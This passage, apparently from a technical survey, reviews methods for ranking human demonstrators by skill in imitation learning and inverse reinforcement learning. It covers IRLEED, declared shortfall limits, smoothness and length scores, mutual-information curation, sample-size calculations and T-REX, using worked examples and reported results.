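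The second experiment includes the spacecraft landing task described earlier. The table shows the results when the methods learned only from recordings. The comparison method, IQ-Learn, treats all demonstrators as one expert. Each figure is a return relative to the best demonstrator's.

| Demonstrators | Average demonstrator | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.46 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
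| Noisy only | 0.54 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator whenever the demonstrations were flawed, including in both settings with bias, where ILEED fell short.

The only human data come from two Atari games. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. On *Qbert*, adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336 and IQ-Learn's from 8,092 to 8,248, but lowered ILEED's from 5,926 to 5,511. On *Space Invaders*, IRLEED's score rose from 768 to 910, and the other two barely changed. However, the human recordings came from web browser screenshots, whose colours and timing differed slightly from the simulator's, so the estimated "bias" of the human source could include the effects of the recording equipment.

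These experiments test the learned reward or policy, but not whether the estimated precisions and biases rank demonstrators correctly.

### Declared limits instead of a noise model

An observer can avoid assumptions about noise by specifying the most reward each demonstrator can lose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) start with one perfect expert and add imperfect ones whose maximum losses are known. They give the example of a racing team with recordings of both professional and less experienced drivers.

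Suppose the expert chooses action 1 and a weaker driver chooses action 2, after which both behave identically. The expert's choice shows that action 1 is at least as good as action 2. If the weaker driver loses at most 0.1, then action 1 is at most 0.1 better. The weaker driver adds no information if they behave just like the expert, or if the limit on their loss is so loose that any behaviour would satisfy it.

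The limit is looser for actions the weaker driver rarely takes. If they choose action 2 only 20% of the time and lose at most 0.1 from that point on, action 2 could be up to 0.5 worse. Rare actions also require more data, and Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the set of possible rewards is never easier than with the expert alone.

Kim and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfect expert and keep every reward under which each demonstrator k falls short of the best achievable total by at most a declared limit, Lₖ. They scale occupancies to sum to 1 and require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

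Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and it shrinks the set exactly when the newcomer's declared limit is below their largest possible shortfall under any reward still in the set. A simpler, sufficient but not necessary condition uses a reward that is equal on all the state-action pairs visited so far and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are perfect under this reward. If they have visited 60 pairs and the newcomer spends 30% of their time outside those pairs, the newcomer falls short by 0.3/60 = 0.005, so a declared limit below 0.005 rules out this reward.

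Two further theorems concern recovery, meaning that the truly best policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. In the first, that policy's shortfall is at most the distance between its occupancy and that of some weighted blend of demonstrators, plus the blend's average limit. The bound is useful if a blend comes close to the best policy and has a small average limit.

The second theorem does not need anyone to be close to the best. Suppose the best policy falls more than δ short under a wrong reward. The data can rule this reward out if they include a demonstrator k with two properties. Under some correct reward, k's shortfall is already within δ of the limit Lₖ, and changing from the correct reward to the wrong one increases the best policy's lead over k. Under the wrong reward,

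k's shortfall = best policy's shortfall + increase in its lead + k's shortfall under the correct reward.

The first term is more than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least Lₖ − δ, so the total exceeds Lₖ. If the data contain such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the best policy falls at most δ short under every remaining reward. But this requires the declared limits to be almost exact.

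Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which other methods fail. In their example for likelihood methods, one demonstrator nearly always chooses a good action, and several others always choose a bad one. If the method assumes that everyone is equally precise, two bad demonstrators are enough to make it prefer the bad action by about 0.7. If it assumes a lower precision for the bad demonstrators, it takes more of them to produce that preference. A strict limit for the good demonstrator rules out any strong preference for the bad action, however many others choose it.

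The example for ranking methods has three actions. A good demonstrator always takes the best one, two mediocre demonstrators nearly always take the second, and a poor one always takes the third. The method is given only three comparisons, in which each of the other demonstrators beats the poor one. It gives all the reward to the second action, because this makes two of the three comparisons more probable. The same method would give all the reward to the best action if it were also given that the good demonstrator beats each mediocre one, so the failure depends on missing comparisons.

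Neither example directly refutes IRLEED. The likelihood method in the first uses precisions fixed in advance, whereas IRLEED estimates precisions and biases.

Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with declared limits, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the likelihood method. They also trained a small language model on examples from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the likelihood method.

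Neither Poiani and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues estimate the limits from the recordings. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, which requires some measure of performance. They leave a more principled way of choosing the limits to future work.

### When every possible reward gives the same order

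The set of possible rewards can rank the demonstrators, whereas recovering the best policy does not. As in the driving example, one demonstrator definitely ranks above another if the first has a higher total under every reward in the set. If the set is defined by linear constraints, a computer can check this by finding the smallest and largest possible differences between the two totals.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work from 2021 that applies similar reasoning to predictions. Some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances are the same under every explanation that fits the data, though the data do not determine which explanation is true.

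Upper limits alone would not rank any of the demonstrators under Kim and colleagues' scaling if all the limits are positive and the demonstrators behave differently. A reward that is almost equal everywhere satisfies every limit, because all behaviour earns nearly the same total, and its tiny differences can favour any demonstrator. Poiani and colleagues' limits have the same weakness, since multiplying a reward by a small enough positive number satisfies them without changing the demonstrators' order. The test therefore needs a minimum difference between good and bad behaviour. One solution is to set the best achievable total to 1 and the worst to 0.

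Suppose three people, Lena, Milo and Nora, operate a robot that can grip a cup by the handle, the rim or the base. The best grip is worth 1 and the worst 0, but nobody knows which grip is best or worst. An observer declares limits for Lena and Milo but none for Nora.

| | Handle | Rim | Base | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Milo | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Nora | 30% | 30% | 40% | None |

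Lena's average reward must be at least 0.7 and Milo's at least 0.5. The base must be the worst grip, because Milo could average at most 0.4 if the rim were worst, and Lena could average at most 0.3 if the handle were worst. Either the handle is worth 1 and the rim between 0.33 and 1, or the rim is worth 1 and the handle between 0.71 and 1.

| Difference in average reward | If the handle is best | If the rim is best |
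|---|---|---|
| Lena minus Nora | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Milo minus Nora | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lena minus Milo | 0 to 0.27 | −0.11 to 0 |

Nora is the worst of the three under every possible reward, although nobody declared anything about her. The order of Lena and Milo is still undetermined. A stricter limit for Lena would not determine it, because she uses both the handle and the rim, and the limit would only force the values of the handle and the rim closer together.

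Knowing that Milo falls at least 0.2 short would help. His shortfall could be at most about 0.19 if the rim were best, so the handle would have to be best, and Lena would rank above him. This conclusion requires the recordings as well as the declared figures, since a shortfall of at most 0.3 for Lena and at least 0.2 for Milo could leave either ahead.

If the declared limit on shortfall is too low, the test can give a definite but wrong ranking. Suppose the handle is worth 1, the base 0.9 and the rim 0. Milo then averages 0.39 and Nora 0.66. Milo's true shortfall is 0.61, which exceeds the declared limit of 0.5. The limit therefore excludes the true reward, and the test ranks Milo above Nora.

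### Demonstrators in several environments

Observing people in more than one environment can narrow the set of possible rewards without any declared limits. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that two experts share a reward and follow the noisy-choice model with the same known precision. Each expert's behaviour in a single environment leaves one unknown per state. With 100 states and four actions, two experts leave 200 unknowns, but their shared reward gives 400 equations, one for each state-action pair. These equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when 199 of them are independent.

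The experts may even act in the same environment if they discount the future differently and a similar condition holds. These conditions are harder to check when the observer has to estimate how the environment works, because small errors can change how many equations appear independent.

The same approach can handle unknown precisions, because the equations are also linear in 1/β. Treating the two experts' values of 1/β as unknowns brings the total number of unknowns to 202. If 200 equations are independent, only a constant and a common scale remain undetermined, so the data determine the ratio of the experts' precisions.

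The constant added to the reward at every step does not change a ranking if all runs have the same length. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* cautions that such shifts are harmless only when episode lengths are fixed or otherwise controlled. If lengths vary, a bonus for every step would favour a slow robot operator over a fast one, because the slow operator takes more steps.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. Whether rain is good or bad in itself does not affect anyone's choices. This ambiguity does not change the ranking of people who work in the same environment and start under the same conditions, because rain would add the same expected amount to everyone's total reward.

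Rewards are harder to estimate when they depend on where an action leads. Skalse and colleagues show that, in this case, observers can learn almost nothing from behaviour in one environment about the reward of an action whose consequences are different in another. Someone who ranks drivers on dry roads may therefore be unable to tell who would be better on ice.

Observing a person in more environments does not separate their precision from a bias that stays the same. If Julia overvalues time everywhere, every environment reveals the same product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). But if her biases vary independently between environments and average to zero, the average of her products approaches βᵢθ as environments are added. Comparing these averages across people would reveal the ratios of their precisions as well as the direction of the reward. This could work for misjudgements specific to one road or one chess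 opening, but not for a misconception that a player like Clara brings to every game.

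## Speed, smoothness and consistency as signs of skill

The methods so far need something that connects the demonstrators, such as shared states, a common best policy or a common reward. A simpler approach scores each recording by how long it took, how smoothly the person moved or how consistently they chose. These scores indicate skill only under an assumption from outside the recordings, for example that skilled people work faster. The assumption also determines which end of the ranking is more skilled, so if it is false for a task, the order is wrong.

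### Length, jerk and spectral scores

The simplest score is episode length, the number of time steps T in a recording. Mandlekar and colleagues call it a proxy for quality, and their robomimic data fit this. Operators in the better, okay and worse tiers averaged 143, 181 and 304 steps when moving a can between two bins, and the order was the same on the other three tasks. Length can only rank people, because taking twice as long doesn't mean someone is half as skilled.

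Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a movement with low average jerk is smooth. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) summarises the motor control research behind the premise that smoothness is a sign of skill. In a skilled reach, speed rises and falls once in a bell-shaped curve, which keeps jerk low. Less skilled people make larger corrections, which require larger and therefore noisier muscle commands.

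Spectral arc length, a measure from rehabilitation medicine, looks for the same smoothness in the speed of the hand or robot gripper. A Fourier transform splits the speed trace into slow and fast oscillations. If Lₖ is the logarithm of the amplitude at frequency fₖ, the score is

SAL = −Σₖ √((fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²).

This smoothness score is the negative length of the curve of log-amplitude against frequency. One clean stroke gives a short curve and a score near zero, while hesitations add fast oscillations that lengthen the curve and make the score more negative.

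Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a simpler score, total spectral power. They transform the gripper's position instead of its speed, square the amplitudes, and sum them over all frequencies. They reason that beginners' corrections and oscillations add high-frequency power, so a low total should indicate skill.

In CuraEval, Xu and colleagues prove that this total does not measure smoothness. By Parseval's identity, a standard result about Fourier transforms,

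W = Σₖ |X(k)|² = T × Σₜ ‖x(t)‖² = T² × (mean squared position),

where x(t) is the gripper's position at step t and X(k) is its transform. The right side does not depend on the order of the positions. Shuffling the frames of a smooth recording into a violent zigzag would leave W unchanged.

Mean squared position varies little between recordings of the same task, with a standard deviation of 3.4% to 4.5% of its average, compared with about 46% for length on the square-nut task. Total power therefore ranks recordings almost exactly by length. On the square-nut task, the rank correlation is 0.999, and the 150 recordings with the least power are also the 150 shortest. The proof applies only to scores that add up power over all frequencies. Spectral arc length keeps the frequencies separate, but Bassi found that it also follows length closely, with correlations of 0.97 on the can task and 0.96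 on the square-nut task. A longer recording has more frequency bins, and noise in each bin lengthens the curve.

### How well these scores find skilled operators

Of the 75 shortest square-nut recordings in CuraEval, 60 came from higher-skill operators, whereas a random choice would average 25. Xu and colleagues also tried a diversity score, which measures how much each recording adds to the variety of paths in the collection. Treating a high diversity score as a sign of skill would have ranked these operators in almost the reverse order of skill. The 75 highest-scoring recordings included only two from higher-skill operators and 51 from lower-skill ones, and they averaged 403 steps, compared with 159 for the shortest 75.

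Sojib and colleagues gave the three tiers 3, 2 and 1 points and kept the half of the recordings with the least spectral power. That half averaged 2.53 points on the can task and 2.47 on the square-nut task, compared with 1.99 for a random half and 2.67 for the best possible half. Given the proof in CuraEval, these results mainly show that length identifies the tiers well on these tasks.

Bassi tested whether smoothness adds anything to speed as a sign of skill. The table gives the probability that a random recording from a better operator ranks above one from a worse operator, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The matched columns include only recordings of similar length.

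| Score | Can, all | Can, matched | Square nut, all | Square nut, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.957 | 0.485 | 0.936 | 0.407 |
| Spectral arc length | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.898 | 0.480 |
| Mean jerk | 0.584 | 0.896 | 0.431 | 0.896 |

When recordings of similar length are compared, spectral arc length loses most of its advantage, while jerk becomes informative. But the matched groups include only 7 recordings from worse operators on the can task and 13 on the square-nut task. These recordings are also unusually short for worse operators. One who normally needs about 300 steps but finishes in 140 to 175 is probably hurrying, which could itself make the movement jerky.

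All of these results come from the same six operators. Hundreds of recordings show that length separates these operators' demonstrations, but they are much weaker evidence about whether length would rank six other operators correctly.

Equipment can also affect the scores. Kulkarni and colleagues found that movements were smoothest when people guided the robot arm by hand, less smooth with a virtual-reality controller and least smooth with a spacemouse, a small desktop joystick. If operators used different devices, their smoothness scores could reflect the device rather than their skill.

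### Careful experts and hasty mistakes

Suppose an expert follows her usual path at half her usual speed because the object is fragile. Her episode length doubles and her total spectral power quadruples, so she ranks lower on both scores than she would at her usual speed. But her mean jerk falls to an eighth, because jerk is a third derivative with respect to time, so she counts as smoother. The premises that skilled people are fast and that skilled people are smooth therefore conflict unless speed is held fixed. Spectral arc length has the same problem. In Bassi's synthetic example, a smooth movement at half speed scored worse than one at full speed that included a clumsy correction.

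In other tasks, going fast is a mistake. Suppose two drivers cover 100 metres that include a pedestrian crossing. One drives through at a constant 15 metres per second, taking 6.7 seconds with no jerk. The other brakes evenly to 5 metres per second over the first 40 metres, holds that speed for 20 metres, and then accelerates evenly back to 15. This takes 12 seconds, with jerk at every change of acceleration. Judged by either duration or jerk, the driver who ignored the crossing would be rated as more skilled.

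In one robomimic dataset, an experienced operator recorded the can task twice from each of 100 starting positions, once placing the can in the correct bin and once throwing it out of the robot's reach. Throwing is quicker. When Bassi compared successes with failures, the shorter recording was the success only about 19% of the time, and the recording with the shorter path only about 3% of the time. The same person made both kinds of recording, so they differ in success rather than skill, but a careless operator who took such shortcuts would score very well on speed and path length.

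Smoothness can be a misleading sign of skill even when every recording has the same length. Bassi examined 3,900 attempts at the can task by a partly trained program, all exactly 150 steps long. Kulkarni and colleagues' second score, trajectory-envelope distance, measures how far a movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself. This score ranked a success above a failure only 37.6% of the time, whereas low jerk identified successes 70.6% of the time. In the failure Bassi illustrates, the gripper hovered in place, opening and closing, and the smoothed copy followed it easily. The successful attempt needed a large, sustained movement that the smoothed copy could not follow.

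### Predictable choices

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score how predictable actions are. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action when the state is unknown, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. The premise is that good demonstrators respond to their situation and do so predictably. A demonstrator who always takes the same action is perfectly predictable but scores zero, because H(A) and H(A | S) are both zero.

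The scores below are for the fast, careful and adaptive drivers from the earlier example, plus a fourth driver who does the opposite of the adaptive one. Their route is 80% clear road and 20% crossings.

| Driver | Fast on clear road | Fast at crossings | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 90% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Careful | 30% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Fast | 90% | 80% | 0.01 |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 0.36 |

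Unlike length, the score picks out the adaptive driver. But it gives the same value to the reversed driver, who speeds up only where people cross, because mutual information measures how closely actions depend on states, not whether the dependence is sensible.

Hejna and colleagues pool the recordings instead of calculating a separate value for each person, and score each recording by its average contribution to the mutual information of the whole collection. A recording scores well if its actions are much more common in the states where they are taken than they are overall. The reversed driver would therefore score badly if most drivers were adaptive, but so would the adaptive driver if most were reversed. This score does depend on how demonstrators' actions compare, and it would count a habit that most of them share as good.

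The method estimates the score from a few hundred recordings by compressing states and actions into short lists of numbers and checking whether similar states come with similar actions. On robomimic, it matched or beat the alternatives at finding the better operators. On a real task of putting a dish in a rack, it reproduced the experts' labels exactly, though the operators had deliberately performed half of those demonstrations badly.

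Averaging the score over time creates another weakness, which Hejna and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who pauses is easy to predict but makes no progress. In the better operators' square-nut recordings, the score was high while the arm moved freely and lowest during the grasp, when timing is hardest to predict. A person could therefore raise their average score by spending longer on the easy parts of a task.

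### Discrimination and inconsistency

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio is a measure of expert judgement for professions in which nobody can check the answers. It divides discrimination by inconsistency. Discrimination is how much a person's responses differ between situations, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the same situation recurs. The premise is that an expert notices relevant differences and responds to the same case in the same way.

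With numerical responses, both parts are variances, and their ratio is the F-ratio statisticians use to test whether groups differ. Suppose three golfers putt twice from each of three distances. The table shows how far each putt travels, in centimetres.

| Golfer | Target at 120 | Target at 140 | Target at 150 | Average error | CWS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 118, 122 | 138, 142 | 148, 152 | 2 | 58.3 |
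| Steady but too strong | 148, 152 | 168, 172 | 178, 182 | 30 | 58.3 |
| Unsteady | 110, 130 | 130, 150 | 140, 160 | 10 | 2.3 |

Ranked by consistency, the golfer who always hits the ball 30 centimetres too far ties for first place, well ahead of someone whose errors are a third as large. This golfer is a consistent novice who has learned one wrong routine and repeats it, so observing more putts would not change the ranking.

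Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the CWS ratio on tasks with known answers. Rankings by the ratio and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 among 12 experienced golfers and 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic under time pressure. The ratio therefore contains information about skill, at least when people know roughly what they are doing. But ranking people by how close they came to the group's average response worked better, with correlations of 0.89 for golf and 0.70 for arithmetic.

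Weiss and colleagues describe a high ratio as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, since someone can respond consistently to an irrelevant feature. But it is necessary only if each situation has one best response, because a chess player who varies between two equally good openings would look inconsistent.

Ordinary recordings rarely meet the ratio's other requirements. The same situation must recur, but in robot demonstrations the objects usually start in new positions. The people being compared must also face comparable situations, because a golfer who putts from one to five metres will show more discrimination than one who putts only from 1.2 to 1.5 metres, even if the two are equally skilled.

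### Finding skill and improving a policy

Most researchers who propose these scores want better training data, so they also test whether a policy learns more from the recordings that a score selects. CuraEval includes the most careful comparison. On the square-nut task, policies trained on the shortest 50% of recordings succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a random 50%. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But none of the main selections significantly beat training on all 300 recordings (79.7%).

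The half with the lowest jerk did about as well as the shortest half, at 77.6%. But the two rankings are slightly negatively correlated (−0.24), and in Bassi's full square-nut sample, jerk was a little worse than chance at telling better operators from worse ones. A score can therefore select useful training data without identifying the skilled operators.

Even perfect knowledge of skill does not guarantee a better policy. Sojib and colleagues trained policies on the half of the data with the best true skill labels. On the square-nut task with exact object positions, those policies succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 87% for policies trained on all the data. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that removing erratic recordings reduces disagreement about what to do in each state, but it also leaves fewer examples and may remove states that the policy needs to learn about.

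How researchers measure success can matter more than which recordings they keep. Xu and colleagues first reported each policy's best result during training, testing it on 50 attempts at a time. By that measure, keeping the shortest three quarters of the square-nut recordings raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the final version of the same policies on 200 attempts, policies trained on the selected recordings succeeded 79.5% of the time, and those trained on all the recordings succeeded 80.5% of the time.

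Defenders of spectral scores report their largest gains on data from less experienced people. Using demonstrations from 15 non-experts, Sojib and colleagues raised success on the can task from 31% to 86% by discarding the half with the most spectral power, compared with 71% when they selected by true skill labels. They also asked five older adults to teach a robot to open a microwave. Keeping 60% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%. However, Xu and colleagues point out that these policy tests include no comparison with a random selection of the same size.

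In Kulkarni and colleagues' test with a real robot pushing a block, training on the half of the demonstrations with the lowest trajectory-envelope distance gave 88% success, compared with an average of 59% for random halves and 68% for all the data. They assume that someone has already removed failed demonstrations, and they accept that a smooth movement may still be a poor one. When Bassi used the same score on the program's mixed successes and failures, training on the selected half gave 24% success, compared with 36% for a random half and 89% for the successes alone. Bassi had to rebuild the score from its published description, so the implementations may differ.

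*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, June 2026) tested several scores on known mistakes. Bedi took demonstrations of a simulated arm carrying an object and made the gripper open too early in 40% of them. The detection column gives the probability that a score ranks a sound demonstration above a defective one.

| Score | Detection | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to nearest recordings, including states | 0.86 | 48.0% |
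| Similarity to the average path | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Unusual actions | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Length | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Spread of actions | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3% |

The policy succeeded 36.0% of the time without any selection and 62.7% of the time with only sound demonstrations. None of the scores based only on actions clearly helped. Smoothness ranked the defective demonstrations higher than the sound ones, but its apparent harm to the policy is within the variation between the three training runs. This failure partly reflects Bedi's choice of a defect that would show up mainly in the states. When the defects were tremor, noise and similar disturbances, the score for unusual actions detected them almost perfectly (0.97) and raised success from 55.3% to 71.3%.

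A follow-up by Bedi (2026), *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, used a more realistic simulator, in which 64 of 80 demonstrations dropped a bowl early. The defective recordings ran to the 500-step limit, while the sound ones ended after about 325 steps. Five scores, including length, separated the two groups perfectly. When Bedi cut every recording to the same length, their detection fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

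The score with the best detection after this correction (0.80) led to a policy that succeeded only 13.3% of the time, while a score with detection of 0.64 led to one that succeeded 90.0% of the time. This may be partly because every method kept 60 recordings when only 16 were sound, so even perfect detection would have left a training set 73% defective. The score with detection of 0.64 also relied on quality labels, because it compared each recording with the average of demonstrations already known to be sound.

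## How much labelled or ranked data is enough

Quality labels can settle what unlabelled recordings leave open, and a few are often enough. The cheapest kind depends on which ambiguity remains.

| What the recordings leave open | Cheapest information that settles it |
|---|---|
| Which end of the order is the good one | One reliable judgement |
| A common scale | One demonstrator's level, or the group's average |
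| Both ends of a line between good and poor behaviour | Two demonstrators' levels |
| Whether everyone shares an error | The right action where the error may occur |
| Everything | Scores for every demonstrator |

Sorting twenty players from scratch takes at least 62 error-free comparisons, because each comparison can at best halve the number of possible orders. If the recordings already give the order but not which end is the more skilled, one comparison between the players at the two ends is enough.

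Since Anna has four times Ben's expertise, a coach needs only one player's level to set the common scale. If the coach knows that Anna's level is 0.8, Ben's must be 0.2. If the coach has to estimate a level from labelled moves, Anna is the better player to examine, because any percentage error in one player's level carries over to the other's, and the percentage error would be smaller for her. After 100 labelled positions with two moves each, the standard error would be about 7% of Anna's level but about half of Ben's.

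Knowing one driver's skill level is not enough to work out the levels of Farah, Greg and Hana, because their recordings give only the ratio of the gaps between them. Knowing that Farah is at 0.8 and Greg at 0.3 is enough to place Hana at 0.5, and it also shows which end of the ordering is more skilled.

### Settling a reversal

LEOS-IL uses the majority of an expert's checks to decide which of its two labels means good behaviour. In the main tests by Pan and colleagues, the lowest accuracy was 86%, for low-skill demonstrators on the Walker2d task. At that accuracy, one randomly chosen query would pick the wrong label as good 14% of the time. With five queries, at least three would have to give the wrong result, which happens about 2% of the time. The table gives the chance of this mistake.

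| Accuracy of the labels | 1 query | 3 queries | 5 queries | 9 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 14% | 5% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

At 60% accuracy, it takes about 100 queries to reduce the risk to 2%. These figures assume independent queries. The answers for five consecutive frames from one recording would probably all be right or all be wrong, so they would be worth little more than one answer.

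Which pairs the expert checks also matters. In the Walker2d test, 90% of the pairs were poor, and only 43% of those that LEOS-IL labelled good really were. An expert who checked five pairs from that group alone would reverse a correct labelling 63% of the time, and checking more would make this error more likely. Checking both groups and comparing how much good behaviour each contains is safer. The other group was only about 0.2% good, so ten checks in each would almost always show which group is better.

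Pan and colleagues varied the number of queries on Ant, the four-legged walker. The table shows the final policy's average reward over five runs.

| Demonstrators | 1 query | 3 queries | 5 queries | 7 queries | 9 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of skill | 5,434 | 5,655 | 6,085 | 5,981 | 5,882 |
| Low skill | 5,810 | 6,011 | 5,932 | 5,944 | 6,131 |

One query did about as well as five. This is unsurprising when the demonstrators vary widely in skill, because over 99.9% of the labels were right. For the low-skill demonstrators, label accuracy in the one-query runs was 96%, so each query had a 4% chance of getting a wrong label. The chance that all five runs would avoid a wrong label was 83%, so their success is weak evidence that one query is safe.

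One query is enough only if the two groups separate good behaviour from poor. Swapping the labels cannot correct a split between motorway and city driving. It also fails for the chess club whose members share a habit. There, the method ranks the three followers in the right order but puts the expert last, and reversing the ranking puts the expert first but the followers in the wrong order.

### Scoring demonstrators without a model

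Without a model to trust, an observer can score each demonstrator's attempts as successes or failures. To tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each demonstrator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 70% and 50%, n is about 90. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives about 356 trials for each of two policies with rates of 70% and 60%. Comparing all 15 pairs among six operators without raising the overall risk of a false difference would increase the 90 attempts to about 165 per operator.

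Researchers often use far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, notes that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two policies for a pancake task, one that succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another that succeeded in 11 of 17. Either could be the better policy, but ten times as many attempts at the same success rates would clearly show that the first is better.

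Having both demonstrators attempt the task from the same starting positions can reduce the amount of data needed, because the observer can compare them position by position. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the requirement at 57 matched pairs for a gap of 20 percentage points in success rate. That figure applies when the demonstrators' outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. If their successes were unrelated, with rates of 70% and 50%, their outcomes would differ in half the pairs and matching would not reduce the amount of data needed.

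Another option is to stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test for doing this without raising the risk of error, and *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32% from such testing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same idea to graded progress scores, which distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a gap that took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures but 18 from graded scores. Graded scores are essential for collections like robomimic's multi-operator data because every recording in them is a success.

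Labelling the right action in a shared state provides more information than scoring one person's recording, because the label grades everyone who has acted in that state. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) combines such shared labels with agreement among classifiers to find the best of many. Its method, CODA, first estimates each classifier's errors by comparing its answers with the group's consensus. It then repeatedly picks the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which classifier is best.

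CODA found a classifier within one percentage point of the best after fewer than 25 labels on over half of 26 tasks, and after fewer than 100 labels on over 80% of them. But on the language task CoLA, its accumulated shortfall over the first 100 labels was 6.1 times that of random labelling. One answer was much more common than the other in that task, and after about 70 labels CODA favoured a classifier that always gave the same answer. Starting from agreement among classifiers can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but it can also lead to a poor choice of classifier.

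### What different kinds of information identify

| Information | What it can fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Levels of the people scored | Levels of everyone else |
| Rankings | Order of the recordings ranked | Size of the gaps |
| Comparisons reliable only for large gaps | Good and poor behaviour | Order within each kind |
| Declared limits on shortfall | A set of possible rewards | Any order that varies within the set |
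| A few trusted demonstrations | What good behaviour looks like | What poor behaviour looks like |

Rankings can also help to order people whom nobody ranked, if they reveal the reward. T-REX is the best-known early method of this kind. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train a neural network to give higher total rewards to higher-ranked recordings. If two recordings have predicted totals R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the second is better is

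exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training raises this probability for pairs in which the second recording ranks higher. A new program then learns to maximise the predicted reward.

With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When online workers compared the Atari recordings, their majority choices were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, yet T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

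A high score did not always mean the learned reward was accurate. On *Q\*bert*, T-REX scored about 32,300, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but its reward predicted the scores of other recordings poorly. The program had found a repeatable trick that none of the demonstrations contained. On *Pong*, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. An observer who used these rewards to rank new players could therefore get the order wrong.

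*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a result that the number of comparisons needed depends on the margin between the options and on how well the comparisons connect them. A pair with a small margin is hard to order. Two groups with no comparisons between them remain unordered relative to each other, however many comparisons people make within each group.

In *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (2023), Cai, Zhang and colleagues consider annotators who can tell expert from non-expert behaviour but cannot rank two experts or two non-experts. For each pair of recordings, the annotator puts the better one in a first pile and the worse one in a second, splitting the pair at random if the two are indistinguishable. If a share α of the recordings is expert, the expert share is 2α − α² in the first pile and α² in the second. With α = 0.3, these are 51% and 9%.

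The piles are two mixtures of good and poor behaviour, like Farah's and Greg's recordings, but the comparisons reveal which contains more good behaviour. If α is known, expert behaviour is

[(1 + α) × first pile − (1 − α) × second pile] / 2α.

Even if α is unknown, the data determine it when neither kind of behaviour contains any share of the other. Each end of the line gives an estimate of α, so if the two estimates disagree even with enough data, some assumption is false.

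T-REX did poorly with these comparisons because it treated every recording in the first pile as better than every recording in the second. On a version of Walker2d with 10% expert data, it scored 1,007, while the method of Cai and colleagues scored 3,343 when given α. But their method assumes that annotators never confuse an expert with a non-expert. If annotators got 10% of those pairs the wrong way round, the formula with α = 0.3 would produce "expert" behaviour that was 14% non-expert. The paper's robustness test varies only the assumed value of α, by up to five percentage points.

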